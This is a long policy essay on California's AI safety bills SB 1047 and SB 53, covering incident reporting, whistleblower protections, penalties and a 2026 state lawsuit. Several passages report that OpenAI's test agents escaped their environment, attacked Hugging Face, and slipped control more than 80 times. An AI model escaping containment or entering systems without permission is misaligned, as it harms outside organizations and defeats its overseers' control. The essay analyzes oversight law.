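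Aviation's methods would need changes to suit AI. Thousands of pilots make similar mistakes, so removing a pilot's name from a report usually keeps them anonymous. Because AI has only a handful of frontier developers, a description of 1,200 agents escaping a test would identify the company to anyone who follows the industry. Protection from penalties is also harder to defend when another company has suffered the damage. LawAI discusses a safe harbor like aviation's for the EU, and a softer version in which regulators treat companies that report everything as acting in good faith.

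### A prosecutor as the recipient

The attorney general was a reasonable choice to receive incident reports if their purpose was to stop dangerous conduct. That office could have sought a court order against a developer and compared the developer's report with its signed statements and protocol. If a company certified in March that its controls worked and reported in April that they had failed, the same lawyers would have seen both documents. Using an existing office also avoided depending on a new one, since the legislature had dropped the bill's planned regulatory division.

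The attorney general was a poor choice of recipient if the reports were meant to help people learn from incidents. A company reporting a mistake to an office that might sue it will have its lawyers write the report, and they will leave out whatever the law does not require, which under SB 1047 was nearly everything. The risk was real, since the attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The bill also expressly exempted protocols and audit reports from public-records requests, but not incident reports. Other exemptions might have protected incident reports, but the uncertainty would have given companies another reason to write little.

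The bill did not require the attorney general to analyze the reports, warn other developers or publish anything. It required the Government Operations Agency to issue yearly guidance on preventing critical harm, and incident reports would have been useful for writing it, but the attorney general did not have to pass them on. If one developer had reported that its method of isolating agents failed, a second developer using the same method might never have heard about it, as happened with the two airlines in 1974.

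SB 53 moved the reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which lacks the power to sue, and exempted them from public-records requests. It improved circulation only a little. The state may share reports with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies but, as LawAI points out, not with other developers exposed to the same failure. SB 53 also does not authorize the office to demand an investigation or a follow-up report.

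Arnold and Llerena list what an official would need to know after an event like the July attack, including how the company detected the breach and how long that took, whether earlier incidents should have served as a warning, how quickly the company told the victim, and which safeguards it would add before restarting the tests. Few companies could answer all of this in 72 hours, and the people who know the answers would be busy containing the damage. Arnold and Llerena therefore suggest a simple notice where a full report would interfere with the response, with the details to follow once the company has dealt with the event. SB 1047's 72-hour deadline would have suited such a notice, but the bill did not require companies to provide the details later.

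### Reports under SB 53 and the 48-hour proposal

Nobody outside the state government appears to know how many reports California has received under SB 53. The reports are confidential, and the first yearly summary is not due until 2027. Even a count of zero would be hard to interpret, since it could mean that the companies had no serious incidents, had serious incidents outside the law's definition, or failed to notice some.

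Newsom's September 2026 order asked for a definition that includes loss-of-control incidents "such as the Hugging Face attack" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight*, 2026). According to CalMatters, the GovOps report recommends more incident reporting and a deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature to put "full incident reporting" into law.

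The broader definition would matter more than the shorter deadline. A 48-hour limit would have made OpenAI's report on Hugging Face due on July 22, a day earlier than under SB 1047 but still a day after the company's public statement. Under SB 53's current definition, OpenAI would not have had to file a report at all, whatever the deadline. But a broader definition will bring in more reports, and Singer and colleagues list how to sort incident information among the decisions California must make early.

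Under the GovOps report, the Office of Emergency Services would also have to investigate, identify lessons and update its safety guidance after each emergency shutdown order, according to UA.News. But such orders should be rare, and an industry learns most from small failures that never become emergencies.

### What a report would have changed at the company

SB 1047's reporting duty would have revealed serious failures of control that a company had noticed, including many that SB 53 leaves out. It might also have improved reporting within the company. The 72 hours could have begun when an engineer discovered an incident, so to meet the deadline, a developer would have needed a quick way for that engineer to reach someone able to file a report. Managers would also have had less time to soften the account, three days instead of several months.

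The bill imposed only a weak duty to correct problems after an incident. Its reporting clause did not require a developer to find the cause or prevent another incident. Because the bill's ban on unreasonable risk exempted evaluation, a company in OpenAI's position could have filed its report on July 23 and resumed the same test on July 24, unless its duty of reasonable care prohibited the test or a court blocked it.

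A company that concealed a known incident would have violated the bill, and the attorney general could have sued. The state would have found it much harder to punish a company for failing to notice an incident, because it would have had to show that the company's monitoring fell short of reasonable care.

The duty would also have eased one form of pressure from rivals. Arnold and Llerena observe that when disclosure is voluntary, companies that offer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't, which gives them a reason to keep quiet. A duty common to all of them reduces that disadvantage. But because the condition "demonstrably increases" is so uncertain, a company that reported doubtful cases would still have looked more accident-prone than a competitor that didn't.

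## Protection and internal channels for whistleblowers

If a company failed to report an incident, an employee who knew about it could have told the state, and section 22607 of SB 1047 would have barred the company from punishing that employee. The section would also have required every developer of a covered model to run an anonymous channel for complaints. Both duties addressed a problem that became public at OpenAI while the legislature was considering the bill.

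### OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

In 2024, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. He risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity, a stake in the company he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, told a US Senate hearing that September that people who refused to sign would lose all their equity. He added that the agreement barred signers from telling anyone they had signed it, the San Francisco Public Press reported.

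OpenAI backed down after the press reported the terms in May 2024, but the law had offered Kokotajlo little protection. Such an agreement can conceal a danger even if the company never sues anyone. When a departing employee signs and says nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether they have no concerns or are staying quiet to keep the money.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because those laws protect people who report illegal conduct, and much of what they feared was not illegal. They asked AI companies for four commitments, which a lawyer at a firm that represents whistleblowers summarizes (Broad-Cavanagh, in *Governor Newsom Vetoes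 SB 1047, Rejecting AI Whistleblower Protections*):

- stop using non-disparagement terms to discourage warnings
- create an anonymous process for raising safety concerns
- support a culture of open criticism
- do not retaliate against employees who go outside the company after internal processes fail

The June version of SB 1047 protected employees only for telling the attorney general that a developer was breaking the bill's own rules, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. It did not cover reports of conduct that was dangerous but legal. The committee's analysis also noted that Wiener had promised to keep working on the whistleblower clause, and by August the clause covered such reports. On September 9, more than 100 current and former employees of companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI wrote to Newsom in support of the bill.

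### What an employee could have told the state

The California Legislature's enrolled text of SB 1047 would have protected two kinds of disclosure. An employee could report that the developer was violating section 22603, the bill's main list of duties, or that an AI model posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm. The second kind covered any model, including one far below the bill's thresholds, and applied "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law".

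In both cases the employee needed "reasonable cause to believe" that the information showed the problem. The protection would have covered someone who honestly misread good evidence, but might not have covered someone who passed on a rumor. The danger also had to be one of critical harm, so an engineer who thought a small model would cheat a few hundred customers could not have relied on this clause, though other laws might have helped.

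The bill would have protected a report only if it went to the attorney general or the state's Labor Commissioner, who enforces employment law. It would have barred the company from preventing such a report, including through employment terms or attempts to enforce them, and from retaliating afterwards.

SB 1047 would have protected ordinary staff in any job, so an accountant who came across evidence of a stolen model would have had the same protection as a security engineer. It also covered corporate officers, as well as contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers "involved with assessing, managing, or addressing the risk of critical harm" from covered models. It is unclear whether that condition applied to contractors or only to unpaid advisers. The Public Press lists board members among those protected, but the bill's text mentions officers and not directors.

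The text also does not mention former employees, the people an exit agreement binds. A company that made a departing researcher sign away the right to contact the attorney general would probably have broken the law, because the researcher was still an employee when signing. It is less certain that the researcher could have safely reported something a year later.

Kokotajlo's case shows a larger gap, because he wanted to be free to warn the public. Section 22607 would not have protected anyone who went to a newspaper, published an essay or spoke to a member of Congress. OpenAI could apparently have complied by rewriting its exit agreement to permit reports to the two state offices and forbid all other criticism.

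Either office could have chosen to publish an employee's complaint, or a summary of it, if it concluded that this would serve the public interest. It would first have had to remove confidential information and anything likely to endanger public safety.

An employee who suffered retaliation could have asked a court for a temporary or preliminary injunction to protect them while the case continued. The attorney general could also have sued. For whistleblower violations that also broke the Labor Code, the bill would have applied that code's civil penalty, which is at most $10,000 per violation, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. That maximum is about 0.5% of the equity Kokotajlo risked. The penalty would have gone to a state enforcement fund, not to the employee.

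### What the company had to set up

SB 1047 would have required developers to provide "a reasonable internal process" through which employees could anonymously report a violation of section 22603 or any other law, misleading statements about the safety and security protocol, or a failure to disclose known risks to employees. Employees would have needed only a good-faith belief that one of these had occurred. Developers would have had to give the same access to people who worked on covered models for their contractors and subcontractors.

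The company would then have had to update the complainant at least monthly on its investigation and any action it had taken. Because complaints could be anonymous, it would have needed something like a numbered case file that complainants could check without giving their names. It would also have had to keep complaints and responses for at least seven years.

The developer would also have had to share each complaint and response, at least once a quarter, with its officers and directors, except those whose conduct was at issue. This provision most directly addressed the problem of bad news not reaching the people who could act on it. Directors would have received the complaint itself rather than a version that managers had softened. If a complaint accused the chief executive, the other directors would still have seen it.

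The channel would have been slow, however. Suppose directors received the last batch of complaints on January 5 and an engineer complained on January 10 about a launch planned for January 20. The first update to the engineer would have been due around February 10, and the directors might not have seen the complaint until early April. The company could have told the directors sooner, but the bill did not require it to, and the directors had no duty to respond.

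Anonymity would also have been limited. If only four people ran a test, a complaint detailed enough to investigate would point to one of them. SB 1047 did not expressly bar companies from trying to identify people who used the anonymous channel. LawAI notes that SB 53, which has a similar channel, does not explicitly bar this either.

A more serious gap concerned internal warnings about dangers that broke no law. Section 22607 banned retaliation for reports to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner. It referred to protections for people who used the internal channel but never set them out. Employees who told a manager about illegal conduct could have relied on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law. But an engineer who told a manager that a model was dangerous, when no law had been broken, would have had no clear protection under either section. The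 bill gave cautious employees a reason to go to the state before their employer, although most companies want employees to raise concerns internally first.

Finally, the company would have had to tell everyone working on covered models about these rights. One option was to post a permanent notice in every workplace, give new hires the same information and periodically remind remote workers. The other was to send a written notice each year and make sure every employee acknowledged it. These requirements are ordinary, but they matter in an industry where employees may have signed agreements that appear to forbid any disclosure.

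### A skipped test on a smaller model

The company in the earlier example has one covered model and ten smaller ones that cost $20 million each to train. At 50 cents per 10^18 operations, each smaller model took 4 × 10^25 operations, well below the threshold. The company is about to release one of the smaller models, and its internal checklist requires testing whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon.

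An engineer who maintains the company's training data notices that the checklist marks the test complete, although nobody reserved computing time for it. She also knows that an earlier version of the model gave two of three outside virologists workable instructions for a dangerous pathogen.

Under SB 1047, she could have reported the danger, but not a violation of section 22603, because that section did not apply to the smaller model. The missing test alone showed only that nobody knew how dangerous the model was, but together with the earlier result it probably gave her reasonable cause to believe that the risk was unreasonable. She could have written to the attorney general, and the company could not lawfully have fired her for it, even if the new version turned out to refuse every such request.

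Section 1102.5 alone would probably not have protected her. It covers any employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the employer broke a law, and it allows reports to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. Ignoring an internal checklist is not illegal, but if the company had told customers in writing that it had completed the test, she might have had reasonable cause to suspect unlawful deception.

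SB 53 offers two routes for reporting. The company in this example has $3 billion in revenue, so it counts as a large frontier developer and must follow its published framework. If the framework promised this test for this model, skipping the test would violate SB 53, and any employee could report the violation. But SB 53's framework duties concern models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the company might have promised nothing about smaller ones.

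The other route is to report "a specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, even without a violation. The model can be any size, since the definition of catastrophic risk refers to any foundation model (a broadly capable, general-purpose model) that the developer makes. The danger must reach SB 53's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. This route is open only to a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains training data probably doesn't qualify.

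If the company broke no law and the danger is large enough, the result depends on who makes the report.

| Who tells the attorney general | SB 1047 | Section 1102.5 alone | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data engineer on staff | Protected | Not protected | Probably not protected |
| Biological-risk tester on staff | Protected | Not protected | Protected |
| Outside tester on contract | Protected, perhaps only if also involved with the risks of the covered model | Not protected | Not protected |

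None of the three would expressly protect any of these people for going to the press, even on the night before the release.

### What the attorney general could have done with the report

Under the whistleblower clause, employees could have revealed things that the documents required by the bill would have missed. A protocol does not record that the chief executive dismissed an objection over lunch, and an auditor who arrives 200 days later may never learn that somebody falsified a checklist. An employee might report either one the same day. But the state would have depended on employees being willing to risk their careers, and it could not have predicted when, or whether, they would come forward.

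The bill did not require the attorney general to investigate a complaint or reply to it. If the complaint concerned a covered model, the attorney general could have demanded the unredacted protocol and sued to stop a violation. If it concerned one of the smaller models, section 22603 would not have been violated, so the attorney general would have had to rely on another law, as Bonta did when he sued OpenAI. LawAI sees the same weakness in SB 53, which gives the attorney general no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law.

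Section 22607 would mainly have penalized companies for silencing employees, not for the dangers those employees reported. A company that accepted the engineer's report, changed nothing and released the $20 million model would have fully complied with the section.

The clause might have slightly reduced the pressure to keep up with rivals. A manager who wants to cut a test short to match a competitor needs the people who run it to cooperate, or at least stay silent. If any of them could safely report the cut to the attorney general, quietly making it would be riskier at every covered developer. The effect would have been smaller for tests that companies could lawfully shorten.

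### Whether legal protection persuades people to speak

Most American experience with whistleblower laws comes from finance, where Congress acted after scandals. After the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which bans retaliation against employees who report certain kinds of fraud. As Broad-Cavanagh explains, the act covers only publicly traded companies and some of their subsidiaries. It therefore did not protect staff at OpenAI in 2024, when the company was private. Even at a public company, the act would often not protect an employee who warned about a dangerous model unless the company had misled investors.

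According to Sayidali and colleagues, the US Government Accountability Office found in March 2026 that sweeping confidentiality agreements discourage reporting because employees do not know that the agreements are unenforceable. A law that only helps people defend themselves after they have spoken does not help a researcher who believes the contract and stays silent.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, prohibits imposing agreements that would impede reports to it, even if they silence no one. The SEC brought a record number of cases under this rule, Rule 21F-17, in fiscal year 2024, and one ended in an $18 million penalty, 1,800 times the maximum in California's Labor Code. The cases show that the SEC enforces the rule and that companies keep writing such agreements, but not how many employees spoke up because of the rule.

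SB 1047 barred a developer from preventing disclosures "through terms and conditions of employment", so an unlawful contract term might have been a violation before anyone tested it. But the ban applied only if the employee had reasonable cause to believe that the information revealed a violation or a danger, so a court might have required an actual employee with specific information to report. The yearly notice would have helped more reliably, because it would have told employees about their rights before they had to decide whether to report.

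Under the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, financial whistleblowers can also receive a reward if their information leads the government to recover money. The False Claims Act offered rewards during the Civil War to people who reported contractors defrauding the army. SB 1047 offered no reward, so an employee with $2 million in equity would have had much to lose by reporting and no money to gain. However, rewards also attract weak complaints, and many early warnings about AI would not lead to a fine from which the state could pay a reward.

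Legal protection can also fail because retaliation is hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her objections played no part in the firing and accused her of unrelated misconduct, which she denies. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right. Even whistleblowers who become well known do not always recover. The Public Press cites reporting that former Meta employees who exposed the company's conduct faced years of unemployment and financial hardship.

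SB 53 makes it a little easier for whistleblowers to prove their case. Once a covered employee shows that a violation probably occurred, the company must prove that it had independent, legitimate reasons for its actions, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. If it fired the employee, it would have to produce evidence of those reasons from its own files. SB 1047's whistleblower section did not expressly shift the burden of proof, although it preserved existing legal protections for reports of illegal conduct.

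### How SB 53 narrowed the protected group

In July 2025, SB 53 still protected employees and contractors who reported risks or violations, according to the California State Assembly. Between September 2 and September 5, lawmakers removed contractors, board members and most staff from those protections, according to the Public Press, which compared versions of the bill. Wiener told its reporter that he could not recall the details of the changes, and his office declined to say who had asked for them.

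Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which had sponsored both bills, defended protecting only a narrow group. He argued that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly against their employers, and that the AI companies had a legitimate interest in their trade secrets. LawAI's argument for a narrow group is that the people who manage these risks are well placed to judge them, so their reports should be better informed.

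Concern about secrets is a better reason to limit who may receive a report than to limit who may make one. SB 53 protects reports about catastrophic risk made to a manager, a responsible colleague, the attorney general or a federal authority, none of whom is a competitor. It also exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests, whereas SB 1047 would have let officials publish complaints. SB 53 could have given contractors the same rights without making the reports any more public.

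Excluding contractors from whistleblower protection leaves a bigger gap in AI than it would in many industries, because AI companies often hire outsiders to attack a model before release or to evaluate its dangerous abilities. Contractors often outnumber employees, according to the Public Press. An outside virologist who sees a model explain how to make a pathogen has direct evidence of the danger but no protection under SB 53. LawAI thinks a contractor who works full time for one company could argue in court for employee status, but few people would risk their career on that argument.

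It is also unclear which employees are covered. "Covered employee" could include anyone with some responsibility for information security, since the theft of a model can be a critical safety incident, or only the few people who work on catastrophic risk. Employees may not know whether their employer is covered either. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI as a large frontier developer from public information, partly because companies rarely disclose how much computing power went into their models. SB 1047 would have posed a similar problem, although its required notices would have told employees of a covered developer about their rights.

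Other critics object to how large the harm must be. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a local advocacy group, told the Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to show that a risk would cause at least that much damage. LawAI points out that a danger of 49 deaths would not qualify, and that New York's general whistleblower law protects reports of significant danger to even one person. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) objects that companies will litigate every word of such definitions, which would make cases slow and expensive. SB 1047 referred to "mass casualties" instead of a specific number of deaths, but it left that term undefined, so employees would also have had to guess whether a risk qualified.

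On LawAI's reading of SB 53, covered employees may report a danger before it causes harm, and any employee may report a violation of the law, such as a false statement about a framework or a failure to follow it. The Public Press goes too far when it lists reports made before any harm occurs as unprotected, apart from predictions of catastrophe. The incidents that require death or injury help define which employees are covered and what companies must report, but employees may disclose other things too.

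SB 53 is stronger than SB 1047 in some respects, although the newspaper also concludes that it protects less "on every measure". SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a lawful but catastrophic danger to a manager, while SB 1047 was unclear on this point. It also allows reports to federal authorities and shifts the burden of proof. SB 53 may be the better law for a member of the safety team who would rather raise a concern inside the company first, but SB 1047 would have been better for almost everyone else.

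The internal channel changed less. Large frontier developers must still accept anonymous complaints, update the complainant monthly and inform officers and directors every quarter. Smaller frontier developers no longer have to provide a channel. LawAI warns that a company may assign the channel to its own lawyers, who owe their loyalty to the company, or to an executive who might be the subject of a complaint. It also notes that employees need only good faith to use the channel but reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. An employee who properly used the channel to report an honest hunch could therefore have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and fired them.

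The $10,000 penalty for retaliation also survived, although it is a hundredth of the maximum for other violations of SB 53. A private lawsuit by an engineer who lost a large salary could cost the company much more. Luskin criticizes SB 53 for not spelling out back pay or compensatory damages, but a law firm's guide, Mondaq's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections For Employees In The AI Sector*, advises employers that covered employees may seek damages, injunctions and attorneys' fees.

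### Proposals to protect contractors and former employees

The GovOps report of November 2026 recommends extending California's protections for AI whistleblowers to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters. The Public Press reports that the expert group that advised Newsom in June 2025 had also recommended covering contractors. But the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that advises employees of frontier AI companies, quotes the group's report as calling coverage of contractors "a central question", with benefits and drawbacks on each side. This suggests that the experts had left the decision to legislators.

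Covering former employees would fill a gap in both SB 53 and SB 1047. People often speak most freely once they have a new job, and someone who resigned over a safety dispute may know which test the company skipped. But the change would accomplish little if the company could still take back their equity. Neither bill mentions such clawbacks. A court might treat one as retaliation, but the employee would have to sue first.

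Other legislators have borrowed from SB 1047 more directly. Colorado's HB25-1212 proposed to protect AI employees who report a substantial risk to public safety "even if the developer is not out of compliance with any law". That wording, as quoted by LawAI, is nearly the same as SB 1047's. In Congress, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Grassley's bill would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of deaths.

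The federal bill covers former employees and independent contractors but "stops there", according to *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), published by the nonprofit AIWI. Sayidali and colleagues, one of whom runs AIWI, want Congress to add unpaid testers, who can lose their access to a model if they find something inconvenient for the company. SB 1047 had already included unpaid advisers on critical harm. Sayidali and colleagues also propose a ban, modeled on the SEC's rule, on agreements that silence whistleblowers, and a sentence that would expressly define taking back equity as retaliation. That sentence would have addressed the threat to Kokotajlo's $2 million more directly than anything in section 22607.

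## Lawsuits, penalties and corporate structure

SB 1047's smallest penalty was for retaliating against a whistleblower, at most $10,000. The largest was a share of the developer's spending on computing to train the model, which could have reached tens of millions of dollars. Section 22606 let the attorney general sue for either penalty, but for the larger one only in certain circumstances.

### Ten percent of the computing cost

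SB 1047's enrolled text capped the penalty for a first violation at 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the covered model, based on average cloud prices at the time of training. The cap rose to 30 percent for any later violation. If that computing cost $200 million, the maximum penalty would have been $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for each later one.

The bill did not explain how to count violations. If a company broke four duties in one launch, a court might have counted the breaches as one first violation and three later ones, for a maximum penalty of $200 million. If it had counted all four as first violations, the maximum would have been $80 million.

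These are modest sums for a leading developer. OpenAI's chief financial officer said its annualized revenue passed $20 billion in 2025. At that rate, the company takes in $20 million in about nine hours and $60 million in a little over a day.

Because the penalty depended on the cost of the model, it would have been a much heavier burden for some companies than for others. The research lab in the earlier example, with a $400 million model and $20 million in revenue, could have owed two years' revenue for a first violation. The company with eleven models would have owed at most $15 million, or 0.5 percent of its revenue. A firm that became a developer by spending $16 million on fine-tuning might have owed only $1.6 million, if a court had ignored the cost of training the original model.

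### What had to happen first

The attorney general could have collected this penalty only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, harm to property or theft, or if it was "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". This threshold is far lower than critical harm. A few thousand dollars of damage to someone's servers would apparently have been enough.

The penalty would have applied only if the violation itself caused the harm. If a company skipped a test for biological weapons and its model later helped a criminal rob a bank, the skipped test would not have caused the robbery. Weak security is easier to connect to a loss, because copying the model is probably theft in itself, even if no one misuses the copy. The penalty would therefore have punished poor security more reliably than poor testing.

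SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, while a company with a $200 million model could have faced up to $20 million for a first violation of SB 1047. But SB 53's penalty does not depend on harm, so it covers some neglect that SB 1047's penalty would not have covered.

| Conduct at a company with a $200 million model | SB 1047, first violation | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Its protocol is too vague to check, and nothing goes wrong | No percentage penalty | Up to $1 million if the framework lacks something the law requires |
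| It skips a promised test, and nobody is hurt | No percentage penalty unless there was an imminent risk | Up to $1 million if the test was in its framework |
| Poor security lets a thief copy the model | Up to $20 million | Up to $1 million if it broke its own framework |
| It unlawfully punishes a whistleblower | Up to $10,000 | Up to $10,000 |

### A hollow protocol that hurts nobody

A company that published a protocol promising "appropriate testing" and then tested nothing would have violated section 22603 at least twice, by writing a protocol too vague to check and by releasing the model without assessing it. If a year passed without harm, the attorney general could still have sued the company, but mainly for a court order requiring it to comply.

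A court could have ordered the company to write a proper protocol and run the tests, and perhaps to withdraw the model until it had done both. It could also have declared that the company had broken the law and ordered it to pay the state's legal fees. It could have awarded damages only if someone had suffered a loss. The bill's list of remedies ended with "any other relief that the court deems appropriate", but a court would probably not have used that phrase to impose a penalty the legislature had reserved for harm or imminent risk.

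The attorney general could have argued that releasing an untested model was an imminent risk, but that would have been hard to prove without test results. A company that tested carefully and found a danger would have left the state much better evidence than a company that did no testing. The bill's wording might have helped the state a little, since it is unclear whether "imminent" applies to "threat" as well as to "risk".

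SB 1047 left existing remedies under other laws in place. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices and allows civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. A breach of SB 1047 would probably have counted as an unlawful practice. A company whose protocol lacked substance might therefore have had to pay penalties, and the amount would have depended on how a court counted violations.

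The company could have waited until the state sued before doing the work it should have done at the start. It would have paid legal fees and suffered some embarrassment, but kept whatever it gained by releasing early.

### How the August 2024 amendments weakened enforcement

Earlier versions of the bill did not make the percentage penalties depend on harm. In a July 2024 letter to lawmakers, Anthropic, which the bill was likely to cover, objected to this and offered to support the bill if they amended it.

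Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions would prevent an AI catastrophe, so enforcing particular ones in advance might lock in bad ones and turn safety work into paperwork. It argued that companies would have a reason to find out what worked if they expected to pay for any catastrophe they caused. Anthropic would still have allowed the state to act before harm occurred if a company failed to adopt or follow a protocol of its own design, if it lied about its protocol, or if a catastrophic risk was imminent.

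The Assembly amended the bill on August 19 and 22, according to the California Legislature's list of versions. The amendments replaced a duty to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety with the more familiar duty of reasonable care, and made the quality of a company's protocol relevant to whether it had met that duty. They also tied the percentage penalties to harm or imminent risk and removed the threat of perjury for false certifications. On August 21, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, although he was not certain.

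Supporters of earlier enforcement argued that the state should be able to enforce a law against catastrophes before one happens. Financial liability also has limits as a deterrent. If a company worth $2 billion causes $30 billion in damage, it can pay at most $2 billion, so the other $28 billion gives its owners no further reason to be careful. Defenders of the final text could point out that the attorney general could still ask for an injunction before anyone was hurt.

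Anthropic's argument is persuasive against detailed state-written procedures, but it is a weak reason to spare a company that ignores its own rules. Anthropic's own proposal would have allowed enforcement in that case. The legislature weakened the monetary penalties more than Anthropic had asked. SB 53 later restored a fine for companies that break their own frameworks, but made it much smaller.

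### What counted as reasonable care

Several of the developer's main duties required only reasonable care, so many lawsuits would have turned on whether the company had been careful enough. The bill made four considerations relevant but not conclusive:

- the quality of the developer's safety and security protocol
- how faithfully the developer implemented and followed it
- whether the protocol, in quality and implementation, was inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers of comparably powerful models
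- the quality and rigor of the developer's investigation, documentation, evaluation and management of the risks of critical harm

These factors all concern the company's conduct rather than what the model can do. Suppose two companies release equally capable models, and criminals use each one to shut down a hospital's computers. One company had tested for this kind of attack, found a weakness, added a safeguard and recorded why it thought that was enough. At the other, a manager had canceled the test to save two weeks. The harm is the same, but the first company has a good defense and the second has very little.

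In the example of the shortened fine-tuning test, the state's lawyers would have wanted the head of product's email approving the change, the testers' messages objecting to it, and any note explaining why a shorter test was good enough. They would have asked who knew about the competitor's launch date and whether anyone mentioned it when the company changed the protocol. Lawyers could have made similar arguments in an ordinary negligence case, but managers would have known in advance from the bill that a judge would examine how they ran the company.

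The emphasis on documentation would have discouraged companies from following the common legal advice to write down as little as possible, because a company with no records would have had trouble proving that its investigation was rigorous. A company might instead have held its frankest discussions through its lawyers, so that legal privilege could keep them out of court, and maintained a more sanitized record for everyone else.

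The attorney general could also have sought punitive damages under a section of California's Civil Code that requires clear and convincing proof of oppression, fraud or malice. Proof that executives knew of a danger and hid it might have met that standard, but proof only that staff forgot to run a test would not have.

### Contracts and subsidiaries

Two clauses would have made it harder for a company to avoid paying for its neglect. One would have voided any contract term that waived liability for violating the bill, made that liability harder to enforce, or shifted it to someone else in exchange for access to the developer's products.

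For example, a hospital software firm might pay $40,000 a year to use a developer's model and accept standard terms requiring it to cover any claim against the developer. If the developer's poor testing led to a $20 million judgment under the bill, the developer could not have passed it on to the firm. The firm could not have run the missing tests, and it probably could not have paid the judgment. The firm would still have been responsible for its own misconduct, since the clause covered only liability for violations of the bill. The clause also did not appear to ban ordinary insurance, because an insurer takes on liability in exchange for premiums rather than access to the model.

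The other clause dealt with corporate structure. A company with billions in revenue could train its most dangerous model in a subsidiary that has $2 million in the bank and rents its computers from the parent. If the state won $20 million from the subsidiary, it would normally have trouble collecting the other $18 million, because the law treats parent and subsidiary as separate persons. SB 1047 would have required the court to disregard that separation and let the state collect the full amount from any of the affiliated companies.

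The state would first have had to prove that the affiliates designed their structure to "purposely and unreasonably" limit or avoid liability, and that the structure would therefore frustrate an injunction or the recovery of penalties or damages. Purpose is hard to prove when a structure also has tax advantages or attracts investors. A memo proposing the subsidiary as protection against SB 1047 would have been strong evidence of purpose, but a well-advised company would not have written one. The clause also would not have helped recover damages from a small, independent developer that caused more damage than it could pay for.

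### Penalties for auditors

The bill had a separate scale of penalties for auditors and for operators of large computing clusters who failed to make the required checks on their customers. The maximum was $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for a later one and $10 million in total for related violations.

The clause appears to contain a drafting mistake. It penalizes an auditor "for a violation of paragraph (6)" of the audit subdivision, but that paragraph imposes duties only on the developer, who must publish the audit report and give the attorney general access to it. The drafters probably meant paragraph (7), which prohibits auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation.

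The mistake would have made almost no difference, because the clause also penalized auditors who intentionally or recklessly violated any other paragraph of the subdivision. An auditor who knowingly made a false statement would have done so intentionally, and so would still have faced a penalty.

The same sentence has a less obvious flaw that could have caused more trouble. It sets the $50,000 maximum "for a first violation of Section 22604", which covers computing clusters, but auditors' duties are in section 22603. Read literally, the sentence gives no specific maximum for an auditor's first violation, only the $10 million limit on related violations. A court would probably have applied the $50,000 maximum anyway, but an auditor's lawyer could have argued that no penalty applied at all.

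Even without these mistakes, the maximum penalty for a first false report was small, at less than 2 percent of the $3 million that each client paid the auditor in the earlier example.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California has since had to bring a case of this kind without SB 1047. On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, four months after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. His office had announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on September 30, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

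The suit names both the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit parent, and OpenAI Group PBC, which it controls. It makes two claims. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and let its agents enter other organizations' systems without permission. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and, in the weeks before the attack, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped the test environment. The second claim is public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights shared by a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

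The complaint includes OpenAI's admission that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reported that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. IBTimes UK cautions that the larger number is OpenAI's own count and not a count of confirmed cyberattacks.

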